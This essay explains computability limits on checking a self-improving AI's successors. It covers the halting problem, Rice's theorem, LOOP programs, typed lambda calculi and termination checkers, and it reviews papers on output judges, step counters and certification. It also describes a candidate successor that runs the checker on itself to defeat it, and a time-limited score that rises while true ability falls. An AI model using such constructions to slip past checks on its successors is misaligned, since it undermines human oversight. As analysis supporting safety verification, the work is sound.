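# Restricting a self-improving system's successors to programs that always halt

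## Programs that always halt, and improvers that write their own successors

A program halts on an input if it stops and returns a result after finitely many steps. A program that searches for a number that does not exist runs forever. Computer scientists call a program total if it halts on every input. They also call the function it computes total, and they call a programming language total if every program in it is total. Most languages in everyday use are not total, because they allow loops with no limit on the number of rounds. Total languages exist, and some computer scientists think programmers should prefer them. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed a style of functional programming in which all computations halt.

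An improver is a program that writes or selects its proposed replacement, called its successor. A checker, which may be part of the improver or a separate program, reads the proposed successor's text and accepts or rejects it. An accepted successor runs in the improver's place and may write a successor of its own. If the checker rejects the proposal, the old improver keeps running and can try again. Guaranteed halting matters here because a wrong acceptance is hard to undo. A successor that loops forever before proposing a replacement ends the chain.

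*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar check on a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. A control function runs a program on its data if and only if a second function has classified the run as harmless to humans. The machine does not rewrite itself, but its checker does much the same job.

Two theorems of computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what programs can compute, show that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. The same is true of almost any other question about what a program does. One response is to accept only successors from a restricted class in which every program halts. How useful this restriction is depends on what it lets a checker determine and which programs it excludes.

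### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers every instance correctly in finite time. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program halts on a given input, and it is undecidable.

The proof is by contradiction. If a program H could decide the question, one could write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. If p halts, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

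The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable depends very little on the kind of machine or language. Strachey (1965) published a version for ordinary programs in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, guided a theorem-proving program through a proof for a form of Lisp.

Turing's 1936 paper deserves only part of the credit it usually gets for proving the halting problem undecidable, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) argue in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* They point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper and that he designed his machines to run forever. He did prove that no program can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to halting. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952,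 and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

The difficulty disappears if there is a time limit. Gregory Chaitin remarks in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* that one can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year. This is of limited help to an improver, because a test run settles only one input and a successor will receive inputs that nobody has tried. A candidate that stops promptly on the first million inputs may loop on the next. A successor with a built-in limit on its number of steps will stop on every input, but a checker that requires such a limit has already restricted the programs it accepts.

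### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. In *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems*, Rice (1953) proved a theorem whose modern form is that any property of the function a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

A short proof, along the lines of the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, turns any checker for such a property into a checker for halting:

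1. Take a program that loops on every input, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, argue about the opposite property instead.)
2. Pick some program a that has the property.
3. For any program p, write a new program r. On input y, r first runs p on p's own text, ignoring y. If that run ever finishes, r runs a on y and returns the result.
4. If p halts on its own text, r computes the same function as a and has the property. If p does not halt, r never returns anything and lacks the property.

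Applying a checker for the property to r would therefore reveal whether p halts on its own text, and the argument about q showed that no program can determine this for every p. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same method to show that their harm question is undecidable. They attach a harmful act to the end of an arbitrary computation, so that harm occurs if and only if the computation halts.

The theorem covers many of the questions one would ask about a candidate successor, such as whether it computes the same function as the present improver, whether it ever returns a particular forbidden output, and whether it returns something on every input. No checker can correctly decide any of these for all programs.

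The theorem, though, covers only the function a program computes, not the program's text, and the idea of a restricted class depends on this limit. A checker can easily tell whether a program contains a "goto" instruction, or whether every loop in it has a stated number of rounds. If a rule about the text guarantees something about behaviour, a checker can secure that behaviour by enforcing the rule.

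### What the theorems rule out

Both theorems are about checkers that must be right about every program, so they don't prevent a checker from being right about a great many. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and Alfonseca and colleagues say that some programs can be predicted to halt. Compilers are an everyday example. In *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), Meyer and Ritchie observed that no algorithm can find every possible improvement to a piece of code, but that compilers still produce shorter and faster programs by looking for obvious inefficiencies, such as two successive instructions that each clear and reload the same register.

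A checker that always gives an answer can make two kinds of mistake about halting. Accepting a program that loops may end the improver's chain of successors, while rejecting a program that always halts loses only one candidate. It is therefore reasonable to want a checker that never accepts a looping program, even if it makes some unnecessary rejections. A checker that rejects everything meets this requirement, so what matters is how many programs that always halt a checker rejects. That number is always infinite, because if such a checker missed only finitely many, a programmer could add those by hand and obtain a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

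An improver writes the candidates itself, so it need not propose programs that its checker cannot handle. Halting is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but this does not show that an improver would run out of acceptable successors, or that the acceptable ones would be poor. Whether either would happen depends on the class of programs allowed.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of restricted languages tend to conflate three largely independent claims about a set of programs: that every program in it halts, that a checker can tell from a program's text whether it belongs to the set, and that some question about the behaviour of its programs is decidable.

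It is possible to check whether a program is grammatically correct in an ordinary language such as Python, but plenty of grammatically correct programs loop forever. Programs confined to 1,000 bits of memory, with the input stored in those same bits, can also loop, but whether they halt is decidable. Such a program has only finitely many possible states, so one can run it until it either stops or repeats a state, in which case it will loop forever. This is decidable only in principle, since there may be more than 2^1000 states to visit. There are also classes with checkable membership in which every program halts but some questions about behaviour are undecidable. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) gives the example of whether a primitive recursive function (one of a family of total functions defined below) ever takes the value 0.

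So a guarantee of halting does not by itself deliver answers to other questions, and a checker can sometimes have answers without the guarantee.

The set of all programs that halt on every input is an obvious candidate for the restricted class, since it excludes only the programs one wants to exclude, but its membership is undecidable by Rice's theorem. There is also no algorithm that lists all of these programs and no others, so a checker cannot work by accepting a candidate when it appears in such a list.

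To see why, take any program p and write a companion program c. On input n, c runs p on p's own text for n steps. If p has halted by then, c loops forever; otherwise c returns 0. If p never halts on its own text, c returns 0 on every input, so it is total. If p halts, c loops on every sufficiently large n, so it is not total. Now suppose some algorithm listed all the total programs and no others. One could run p on its own text while watching the list for c. Eventually either p would halt or c would appear, which would decide, for any p, whether p halts on its own text. No algorithm can do this.

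By contrast, an algorithm can list any class with checkable membership by writing out all possible texts in order of length and keeping those that pass the check. A class of total programs with checkable membership therefore always leaves out some total programs. It also leaves out some total computable functions entirely, with no program in the class to compute them. Matos notes that no model of computation captures exactly the total computable functions, because no algorithm can enumerate them.

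### LOOP programs

Meyer and Ritchie described what is probably the simplest useful class of this sort. A LOOP program works on registers, each holding a non-negative whole number of any size. It has five instructions: X = Y copies one register to another, X = X + 1 adds one, X = 0 clears a register, and LOOP X and END mark the start and finish of a block to repeat. If X holds the number x when the program reaches LOOP X, the block runs x times, even if it changes X.

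Addition and multiplication look like this in the lecture notes of Tourlakis (2020), in *A Programming Formalism for PR*, with minor changes of notation. The program on addition leaves the sum of X and Y in Y:

```
LOOP X
  Y = Y + 1
END
```

For multiplication, Z starts at 0 and ends as the product of X and Y:

```
LOOP X
  LOOP Y
    Z = Z + 1
  END
END
```

With 2 in X and 3 in Y, the inner block adds one to Z three times, the outer block does this twice, and Z ends at 6. There is no instruction for subtracting, but a program can subtract by letting one register lag behind another:

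```
T = 0
LOOP X
  X = T
  T = T + 1
END
```

If X starts at 3, the three rounds leave it at 0, then 1, then 2, so the program subtracts one from X, except that it leaves 0 at 0. Meyer and Ritchie illustrate why the rule about the count matters with a loop on X whose block is X = X + 1. Under their rule, the loop doubles X and stops. If the program looked up X again on each round, it would never finish for any starting value above zero.

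Every LOOP program halts, and Tourlakis proves it by building programs up from their parts. A single assignment halts. If P and Q halt, then P followed by Q halts. If P halts, then a loop around P with x in its register is equivalent to x copies of P in a row, so it also halts. Checking whether a text is a LOOP program is just as simple. The checker confirms that each line has one of the five forms and that the LOOPs and ENDs pair up like brackets.

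The functions that LOOP programs compute are exactly the primitive recursive functions, which logicians had studied for decades before. These are the functions one can build from zero, the successor function x + 1 and functions that pick out one of their inputs, by substituting functions into one another and by the following scheme, where g and h are functions already built:

```
f(x, 0)     = g(x)
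f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))
```

A LOOP program implements the scheme with a single loop. It stores g(x) in a register, then runs the loop y times, each time replacing the stored value with the result of h. Multiplication is an example, with x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x.

LOOP programs can compute a wide range of functions. Meyer and Ritchie list exponentiation, the xth prime number and the xth decimal digit of the sine of ½, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes virtually every function of ordinary mathematics outside logic and computability theory. LOOP lacks open-ended search, which tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until something works, with no limit set in advance.

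A program that always halts can still run for an impractically long time. Meyer and Ritchie bound a program's running time using its length and how deeply its loops are nested, and the bounds grow very quickly. At depth two they come from applying 2^x repeatedly, and at depth three from repeatedly applying a function whose value is a tower of 2s of height x. They write that a program that actually needs the bound for depth seven would run beyond the lifetime of the Milky Way on an input larger than two, and might as well contain an infinite loop. A checker that tests only for membership in LOOP will accept such a program.

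### Typed lambda terms

The other important family comes from the lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s as a formal account of calculation. *A Study In Meta* (Verkleij, 2021) describes the versions relevant here. A term is a variable x, a function λx. M that takes an input x and returns M, or an application M N of one term to another. Evaluation has one rule, beta-reduction, which turns (λx. M) N into M with N substituted for x. A term is in normal form, the equivalent of a final value, when the rule no longer applies anywhere in it. Different orders of evaluation never lead to different normal forms, apart from the names of variables.

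Some terms have no normal form. The standard example is (λx. x x)(λx. x x). The function on the left applies its input to itself, and its input is a copy of the same function, so every step of evaluation gives back the original term. The usual way of writing recursive functions in the calculus also relies on self-application.

Types are a way of keeping such terms out. In the simply typed lambda calculus, each variable carries a type. There are basic types, and for any types σ and τ there is a type σ → τ of functions from σ to τ. An application M N is legal only if M has some type σ → τ and N has type σ, and the result then has type τ. The function that applies f twice is a typical legal term:

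```
λf:τ→τ. λx:τ. f (f x)
```

Its type is (τ → τ) → (τ → τ). Given the identity function λy:τ. y and some value a of type τ, it evaluates as follows:

```
(λf:τ→τ. λx:τ. f (f x)) (λy:τ. y) a
→ (λx:τ. (λy:τ. y) ((λy:τ. y) x)) a
→ (λy:τ. y) ((λy:τ. y) a)
→ (λy:τ. y) a
→ a
```

Now consider x x. The first x is the function, so it must have a type σ → τ, and the second is its input, so it must have type σ. But x has only one type, so σ and σ → τ would have to be the same, which is impossible because no finite type can be a proper part of itself. The term is therefore illegal, and so is any term that contains it. A checker can establish this from the text by working out types from the innermost parts of a term outward and rejecting the term at the first application whose types do not match.

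The rule also rejects some harmless terms, as any such checker must. Simple types exclude (λx. x x)(λy. y), for example, even though it reaches the normal form λy. y in two steps.

Excluding x x removes the best-known way to loop, but it doesn't prove that no other way exists. That requires a theorem about the whole calculus, and Verkleij cites William Tait for the classical proof. The theorem establishes strong normalization, which means that no legal term has an infinite sequence of reductions, so every way of evaluating it ends. Weak normalization requires only that each term have at least one sequence of reductions that ends in a normal form. The untyped term (λy. z)((λx. x x)(λx. x x)) shows the difference. The function on the left ignores its input, so applying it immediately gives z, but an evaluator that starts with the input never finishes. In a strongly normalizing calculus, the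 order of evaluation can affect how long a program takes, but not whether it halts.

The simply typed calculus is too weak for most purposes. Verkleij notes that with Church's encoding of numbers at a single fixed type, the calculus can express only a slight extension of the polynomials, which excludes exponentiation. Logicians have devised stronger calculi that are still strongly normalizing. System T adds numbers and a recursion operator. System F adds polymorphism, which lets one term work at every type, and F-omega extends System F with functions from types to types.

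System F allows some self-application. If x is a function that, for every type α, takes an α and returns an α, then x can take itself as an input, because its own type is one of those types. But System F is strongly normalizing, so (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which never halts, still has no type in it.

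## The view that every successor should be guaranteed to halt

Supporters of the restriction accept that no checker can sort arbitrary programs into good and bad, so they propose building only programs whose good behaviour follows from how they are put together. One version of this argument comes from recent work on AI safety and another from programming language design in the 1990s. Both apply to a self-improving system because it can choose how to build its successors.

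### Systems composed from proved parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outer alignment, whether people have correctly stated what they want from an AI system, from inner alignment, whether the system does what they stated. The paper sets outer alignment aside by assuming a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input.

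By Rice's theorem, no program can determine this for every system. The paper also gives a direct argument, modeled on the halting proof, in which a system runs the supposed verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. As Melo and colleagues put it, "The keyword here is arbitrary": the argument works only if people are free to write such a system.

Proponents of this view suggest starting with a finite set of models and operations. They would prove that each model has the desired property and that each operation preserves it, then build every further system by combining these models and operations a finite number of times. This allows infinitely many systems, all of which have the property because their parts do, much as every LOOP program halts because its parts halt.

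An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each made of a finite number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Each operation takes finite time, so the whole network does too. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, also halts if it runs for a fixed number of rounds.

If such a network takes inputs of exactly L bits, one can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and show every output to the judge. Alignment is therefore decidable for these networks, though the check is impractically slow unless L is small.

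Filtering the network's outputs takes less work. The system runs the network and releases its output if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, the system releases a substitute that the judge accepts. The paper assumes that at least one acceptable output exists for every input. In its toy example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network could return a number above 1, but a final step that clips every number to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability.

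This works without anyone having to understand the network, but the judge has to run every time, and the substitutes may make the system less accurate. Melo and colleagues see Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful outputs from language models, as a similar method used in practice. However, those filters learn what to block from data, so there is no proof that they catch everything.

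Halting matters less to the filter than the paper's title suggests. If the network looped forever, the filter would release nothing, and so nothing bad. Halting ensures that an answer always arrives, provided the judge halts too. This helps a self-improving system because a successor that never answers ends the chain of successors.

### The agent loop and the step counter

The guarantee is easy to lose. A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces a token that marks the end. It isn't guaranteed to produce that token, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop in which a program calls the model, acts on its output, feeds back the results and calls it again, often until the model's output indicates that the task is done. Unless someone caps this loop too, the agent may never halt, even though each call to the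 model does. The judge has approved only single outputs, not the run as a whole. Some methods deliberately prolong a model's reasoning. Melo and colleagues mention a reasoning model called s1, whose developers suppress the token that ends its reasoning and append the word "Wait" to make it continue.

The proposed remedy is a counter that forces the system, after a set number of steps, into a final state that no later input can make it leave. The counter can sit outside the model or among the model's own parameters, where it eventually replaces every output with a fixed one. The system can also end in a small set of states rather than a single one, as long as it can never leave the set. The suggested design has about 2^5 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one, and a time limit on the order of 2^80 steps.

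They also suggest building the limit into the system's goal, with a utility function of the form

```
U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)
```

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t and eventually exceeds any reward. They compare the alternative to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until the house floods. This seems weaker than a counter. A counter stops any program, while a penalty stops only a system that really does maximize U, and whether it does is the inner alignment question again.

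A chain of successors is itself an outer loop, so it can go on forever even if each successor has its own counter and halts. A single counter passed down the chain would end it. Melo and colleagues seem closer to wanting the single counter, since they liken the halting constraint to biological mortality and think AI systems should not run indefinitely.

The paper restates known theorems for an AI audience and reports no experiments. It stresses that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. The filter could produce a provably misaligned system if someone reversed the judge. The paper's claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is true for inputs of fixed length but not in general. The paper presents its argument as support for a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build advanced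 AI only from components with proven safety properties.

### Ordinary reasoning about programs

David Turner, who designed the functional programming language Miranda, argued for total languages thirty years earlier and for a different reason. A functional program is a list of equations, and its attraction is that one can reason with the equations as in school algebra. He complained that in existing languages this was not quite true. An example from Turner's *Total Functional Programming*, a 2004 successor to his 1995 paper, shows why:

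```
loop :: Int -> Int
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

The first line declares that loop takes an integer and returns an integer. Setting n to 0 in the second line gives loop 0 = 1 + loop 0, and subtracting loop 0 from both sides gives 0 = 1. The mistake is to treat loop 0 as an integer when it is a computation that never ends. To allow for such cases, the theory of these languages adds to every type an extra value, ⊥, which stands for a computation that loops or crashes.

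The extra value ⊥ invalidates a lot of simple reasoning. One can't assume that e − e = 0, because e might be ⊥. Ordinary induction proves a statement for all numbers by showing that it holds for 0, and that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, but those two steps don't cover ⊥. A total language has no ⊥, so both kinds of reasoning are valid. An improver that tried to prove facts about a successor before running it could then use the successor's equations as premises without first proving that each expression has a value.

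Turner claims two further benefits. The order of evaluation cannot change the result, so implementers can choose whichever order saves memory or lets parts run in parallel. Language designers also have fewer decisions to make. For example, there is only one version of the operator "and", whereas a language with ⊥ allows four, which differ in what they return when one side is undefined.

He says language designers must choose between security, meaning a total language in which every program halts, and universality, meaning a language that can express every program that halts along with many that don't. They chose universality in the early years of computing, and he thinks "it may be time to reconsider". He accepts that a total language cannot express its own interpreter, and he uses a separate kind of infinite data, called codata, for programs that must keep running, such as operating systems.

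### Three rules on the text of a program

Total languages already existed in 1995, notably the type theory of the logician Per Martin-Löf, but Turner considered them too complex for first-year students. He wanted a language in which a compiler could enforce halting from a program's text alone, without asking the programmer for proofs, and he proposed three rules for it.

The rule on cases requires every operation to return something on every input. *Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015), a summary of the 2004paper, gives the later wording, which is that a function defined by cases must cover all of them. Division by zero therefore needs an answer, and 0 / 0 is defined as 0. A function that returns the first item of a list needs something to return when the list is empty, and the caller can supply that value as an extra input.

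The rule on data types is that a type may refer to itself, but not as the input of a function stored inside it. Without this rule one could write the following, adapted from an example in Seo's summary, where X is any type:

```
data Knot = Tie (Knot -> X)

selfApply :: Knot -> X
selfApply (Tie g) = g (Tie g)

stuck :: X
stuck = selfApply (Tie selfApply)
```

A value of type Knot is a function on Knot values, wrapped in a constructor called Tie. The function selfApply takes a wrapped function g, unwraps it, and applies it to the wrapped g. Evaluating selfApply (Tie selfApply) therefore gives selfApply (Tie selfApply) forever, although no function calls itself by name. This is a form of the looping term (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which simple types exclude but which can be written once a type like Knot is added.

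The rule on recursion is that a function may call itself only on a part of its input. A natural number is either Zero or Suc n, the number after n, so the factorial function passes:

```
fac Zero    = 1
fac (Suc n) = Suc n * fac n
```

The recursive call is on `n`, which is a part of `Suc n`. Every piece of data is finite, so a function can take it apart only finitely many times. The function `loop` fails the test because it calls itself on its whole input.

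It is not obvious that three rules are enough. *Strong functional programming (2012)*, a blog post on the same ideas, leaves open how anyone would know that they had found all the rules. As with the typed lambda calculi, the answer has to be a theorem about a particular language. In *A predicative analysis of structural recursion*, Abel and Altenkirch (2002) proved that every program that passes their checker reaches a final value, for a small language with similar restrictions. The checker, called foetus, tests recursive definitions for calls on smaller inputs.

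### Rewriting quicksort

The recursion rule rejects some familiar programs that always halt. One is quicksort, which takes the first item of a list, splits the rest into items no larger than it and items larger than it, and sorts the two halves separately. Here Cons a x is the list that starts with a and continues with x, and ++ joins lists:

```
qsort Nil        = Nil
qsort (Cons a x) = qsort (smaller a x) ++ [a] ++ qsort (larger a x)
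```

The list `x` is part of the input, so a recursive call on `x` would be fine. But `smaller a x` is a new list that another function has built. Quicksort halts because this list is never longer than `x`, but a checker that looks only for parts of the input cannot verify this, since it depends on what `smaller` does.

Turner's replacement is treesort, which puts the items into a tree and then reads them off in order. It can be written as follows:

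```
data Tree = Leaf | Node Tree Nat Tree

insert b Leaf         = Node Leaf b Leaf
insert b (Node l a r) = Node (insert b l) a r,   if b <= a
                      = Node l a (insert b r),   otherwise

build t Nil        = t
build t (Cons a x) = build (insert a t) x

flatten Leaf         = Nil
flatten (Node l a r) = flatten l ++ [a] ++ flatten r

tsort x = flatten (build Leaf x)
```

Every recursive call now takes part of an input. The function insert goes into one branch of the tree, build moves along the list, and flatten visits both branches. The tree in build grows with each call, but build still halts because the list shrinks.

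Replacing quicksort with treesort loses no speed. On the list 3, 1, 4, 2, quicksort compares 1, 4 and 2 with 3, and then compares 2 with 1. Treesort puts 3 at the top of the tree and makes the same four comparisons as it inserts 1, 4 and 2. Turner notes that every version of quicksort has a matching treesort.

Another of his examples is the fast way to compute x^n, which repeatedly squares x and halves n. The rule rejects the recursive call on n/2 because the program computes n/2 by division rather than getting it by taking n apart. If the program first converts n to a list of binary digits, it can recurse along the list with the same number of multiplications, up to a constant factor.

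Turner also describes a general method, which he calls a "sledge-hammer". If one can compute an upper bound on how long an algorithm runs, one can pass the bound to the program as an extra number and subtract one at each call. This makes the recursion run on that number, known as fuel, and so satisfies the rule. The step counter of Melo and colleagues works in much the same way. But Turner's fuel starts at a proven bound and so never runs out early, while a fixed limit may cut off a run that was about to finish.

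He estimates that around 80% of the algorithms people usually write obey the rule, and conjectures that with practice programmers could rewrite the rest without making them fundamentally slower. He bases the estimate on his own experience with examples, not a survey. He mentions Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor as one that is hard to express naturally under the rule.

### How later checkers widened the rule

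Termination checkers are now standard in Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, languages for writing both programs and computer-checked mathematical proofs. In these languages a proof is a kind of program, so a program that loops forever could make the logic inconsistent. The *Recursive Definitions* chapter of Lean's reference manual explains that unrestricted recursion would permit circular proofs, which assume the statement they are meant to prove.

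All three languages start from recursion on parts of the input. Agda's *Termination Checking* explains that the part can lie several layers deep, so a function that receives n + 2 may call itself on n. A function of two inputs passes the check if each recursive call either shrinks the first input, or leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second. The second input may grow whenever the first shrinks, but the first can shrink only a finite number of times, so the function still halts. Turner's full rule already allowed this pattern.

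Rocq checks a function's inputs from left to right for one that shrinks in every recursive call. Its checker can also analyze some of the operations used in those calls, which lets it accept a version of Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm replaces the pair a, b with b, a mod b until the second number is 0. Pennings (2025), in *Well-founded recursion in Rocq*, reports that Rocq rejects the obvious definition but accepts one that writes the nonzero b as S b', the number after b'. In that form a mod b simplifies to a subtraction from b', and the checker accepts the result of such a subtraction as a part of the original number. The two definitions describe the same calculation, so acceptance can depend on small details of wording.

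A larger change is well-founded recursion, in which the programmer names a quantity that gets smaller with every call and cannot get smaller forever. The quantity, called a measure, need not be an input or a part of one. Division by repeated subtraction is an example from Lean's manual:

```
div n k = 0,                    if k = 0 or k > n
        = 1 + div (n - k) k,    otherwise
```

The measure is n, and Lean needs a proof that n − k is less than n. This holds because the program makes the call only when k is between 1 and n. Lean often finds such proofs automatically, and when it fails the programmer can write one. Lean accepts quicksort unchanged, given the length of the list as the measure and a proof that splitting a list never produces a longer one.

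In 1995 Turner considered but rejected well-founded recursion, because the compiler would have to check proofs and he wanted to keep programs and proofs separate. Those reasons were reasonable for a teaching language, but they are weaker for an improver. An improver that can write a good successor may well be able to prove that the successor halts, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

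These languages also let programmers bypass their termination checks. In Agda, a programmer can switch off the check for a function by labelling it as terminating, though a safe mode forbids this. Rocq has a similar setting. Lean lets programmers mark a function "partial", which means it may loop forever but can still run in a compiled program. *Recursive Definitions in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) also describes a "brand-new" method in Lean for defining and reasoning about certain functions that do not halt on every input. So a program that Lean accepts may not halt. A checker for successors would have to forbid these exceptions in the successor and in every function it calls.

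## The view that safety checking and generality exclude each other

A checker that forbids these exceptions accepts only programs in a language that is not Turing-complete. A Turing-complete language can express every computation that any program can perform, given unlimited time and memory. Some researchers think a general intelligence needs that power. Gumbau Mezquita made the broadest version of this argument in June 2026. He holds that the expressive power a general intelligence needs also makes it impossible to certify permanently, so a system that people could certify permanently would no longer be general.

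He is replying in part to Melo and colleagues. He grants that one can check a single fixed, finite machine by trying every possibility, but he argues separately, using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, that this does not extend to all finite machines at once. His main claim is that no algorithm can extend the result of such a check to the machine after it changes itself.

### The persistence theorem

Every program has a number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and φₓ is the function that program x computes, which is undefined on any input where x loops. A transition operator Φ is a total computable function from program numbers to program numbers. If the present system is program x, its successor is program Φ(x), the next is Φ(Φ(x)), and so on. Because Φ is total, it always produces a successor, but that successor may loop on some inputs.

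Let P be a safety property of functions. The theorem assumes three things:

- If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function as each other.
- The nowhere-defined function, which a program computes by looping on every input, lacks P, and its successor lacks P too.
- At least one function has P but has a successor that lacks it.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x), the result of the step, either both have P or both lack it.

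The proof applies Rice's theorem one level up. By the first assumption, Φ acts on functions and not just on program texts, so one can define a new set of functions:

```
Q = { f : f has P if and only if Φ(f) has P }
```

Membership in Q depends only on the function a program computes. The nowhere-defined function is in Q because it lacks P both before and after, but the function that loses P is not. Membership in Q is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

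To show that such operators exist, Gumbau Mezquita takes P to be totality, the property of halting on every input. His operator Φ turns a program x into one that returns φₓ(0) on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. Φ therefore turns a program for the identity function, which is total, into a successor that halts only on input 0.

He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, unless the function the system computes will never change again. He adds that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be general itself, and if it also modified itself, the theorem would apply to it too.

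### A gap between the theorem and the conclusion

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown. The difficulty may come entirely from those programs. In his own example, if x is total, its successor loops on every input except 0 and so is not total. An algorithm that always answers "no" is therefore right about every system known to be safe.

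The conclusion holds for some other operators. Suppose P is the property of halting on input 0, and each successor does on input y what its predecessor did on y + 1. Then the successor of x has P exactly when x halts on 1, which no algorithm can decide in general, even given that x halts on 0.

A system can also keep changing and still have lasting certification. For example, if an operator adds 1 to every output and the original program is total, every successor is total too, yet no two programs in the chain compute the same function. The theorem does not cover this operator because no function loses totality. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an operator limited to a small, fixed set of changes may fall outside his theorem, though with less capacity for self-improvement. This seems to leave room for the proposal to accept only successors from a total class, so the disagreement is about how much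 capacity is lost.

### What the argument leaves standing in a total class

The theorem as stated does not apply inside a total class, because no such class contains the nowhere-defined function. That function also fits ordinary safety rules poorly. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a program that runs forever without visible action lacks P, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) counts such a program as safe under a rule of the form "never do this".

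That assumption is easy to repair, because Rice's theorem needs only one function in Q and one outside it. The proof's dependence on looping is harder to remove. The proof turns an arbitrary program p into one that loops on every input if p never halts, and no class of programs that always halt can contain every program built this way.

A checker for LOOP programs can establish that every successor halts on all of its infinitely many inputs by applying a rule to the program text, without running the program. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a finite part of a system's behavior, so some chain of successors will pass every check while misbehaving in ways the verifier did not inspect. This is true of verifiers that rely on test runs, but not of a checker that establishes halting from the program text.

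Whether a successor keeps other properties can still be undecidable. Suppose the safety rule forbids returning 0, and the operator subtracts 1 from every output, leaving 0 at 0. Take any LOOP program g and let f return g's output plus 1. Then f is safe because it never returns 0, and its successor computes the same function as g. The successor is therefore safe exactly when g never returns 0, which no algorithm can decide for every LOOP program g. All the programs here are LOOP programs, so Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion can still hold under the restriction even though his proof doesn't.

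An improver can still choose successors for which it has a proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares checkers that guess from a change's features with checkers that accept only changes they can prove safe. In the paper's model, a guessing checker reviews a million proposals and is expected to make one wrong acceptance in total. Its acceptance rates for safe changes, summed over those proposals, come to at most about 87. A proving checker's rates add up to about 500,000, with no wrong acceptances.

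The proving checker starts from parameter settings known to be safe by some margin m. If a change of size s can shift the system's behavior by at most L × s, every change smaller than m/L is safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this method accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimate of L was right. So the system need not stop making certified changes. But Scrivens measures how many changes are accepted, not how much they improve the system, and an endless series of small adjustments falls far short of general intelligence.

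### Candidates that depend on the checker

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that does not depend on a successor that loops forever. A program scores 1 if it returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program p returns 0 on that input. A candidate successor q uses its own source code to run the checker on the pair p and q, then returns 0 if the checker accepts q and 1 if the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts q, it has accepted a program no better than p. If it rejects q, it has missed an improvement. Because the checker always halts, q also halts on input 0.

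This argument does not carry over to total classes as it stands, because q has to run the checker. If every program must be a LOOP program, an exact checker for this score can run p and q on input 0 and compare the results. No LOOP program can interpret every LOOP program, as this checker does, so the checker is outside the class and q is not available as a candidate. Moser and colleagues do not work out this case, and they leave open which restrictions on proposed changes restore which guarantees.

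If the checker scores only what a candidate does within T steps, a candidate that runs the checker inside itself can't finish within the limit, so the trick fails. But a time limit can also reward successors that solve fewer tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all ten too slowly to get credit. Each successor solves one more task quickly and one fewer overall. After five updates, the measured score, which counts only tasks solved in time, has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score, which counts all tasks solved, has fallen from 10 to 5. Every program in this chain halts on every task, so requiring totality would not have prevented the decline.

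*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives another form of the claim that safety and generality conflict. It proves that no system is accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The paper defines a system as accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

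The simplest version of the proof uses a program that runs the system on its own code to check whether it always halts. If the system answers yes, the program loops; otherwise it returns 0. An accurate system can't answer yes, because the program would then loop, so the program halts. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can follow this reasoning, so people can solve a problem that the system cannot. The proof's definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single program. A self-improving system loses nothing by rejecting that program if it never needs it as a successor.

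### Whether general intelligence needs Turing-completeness

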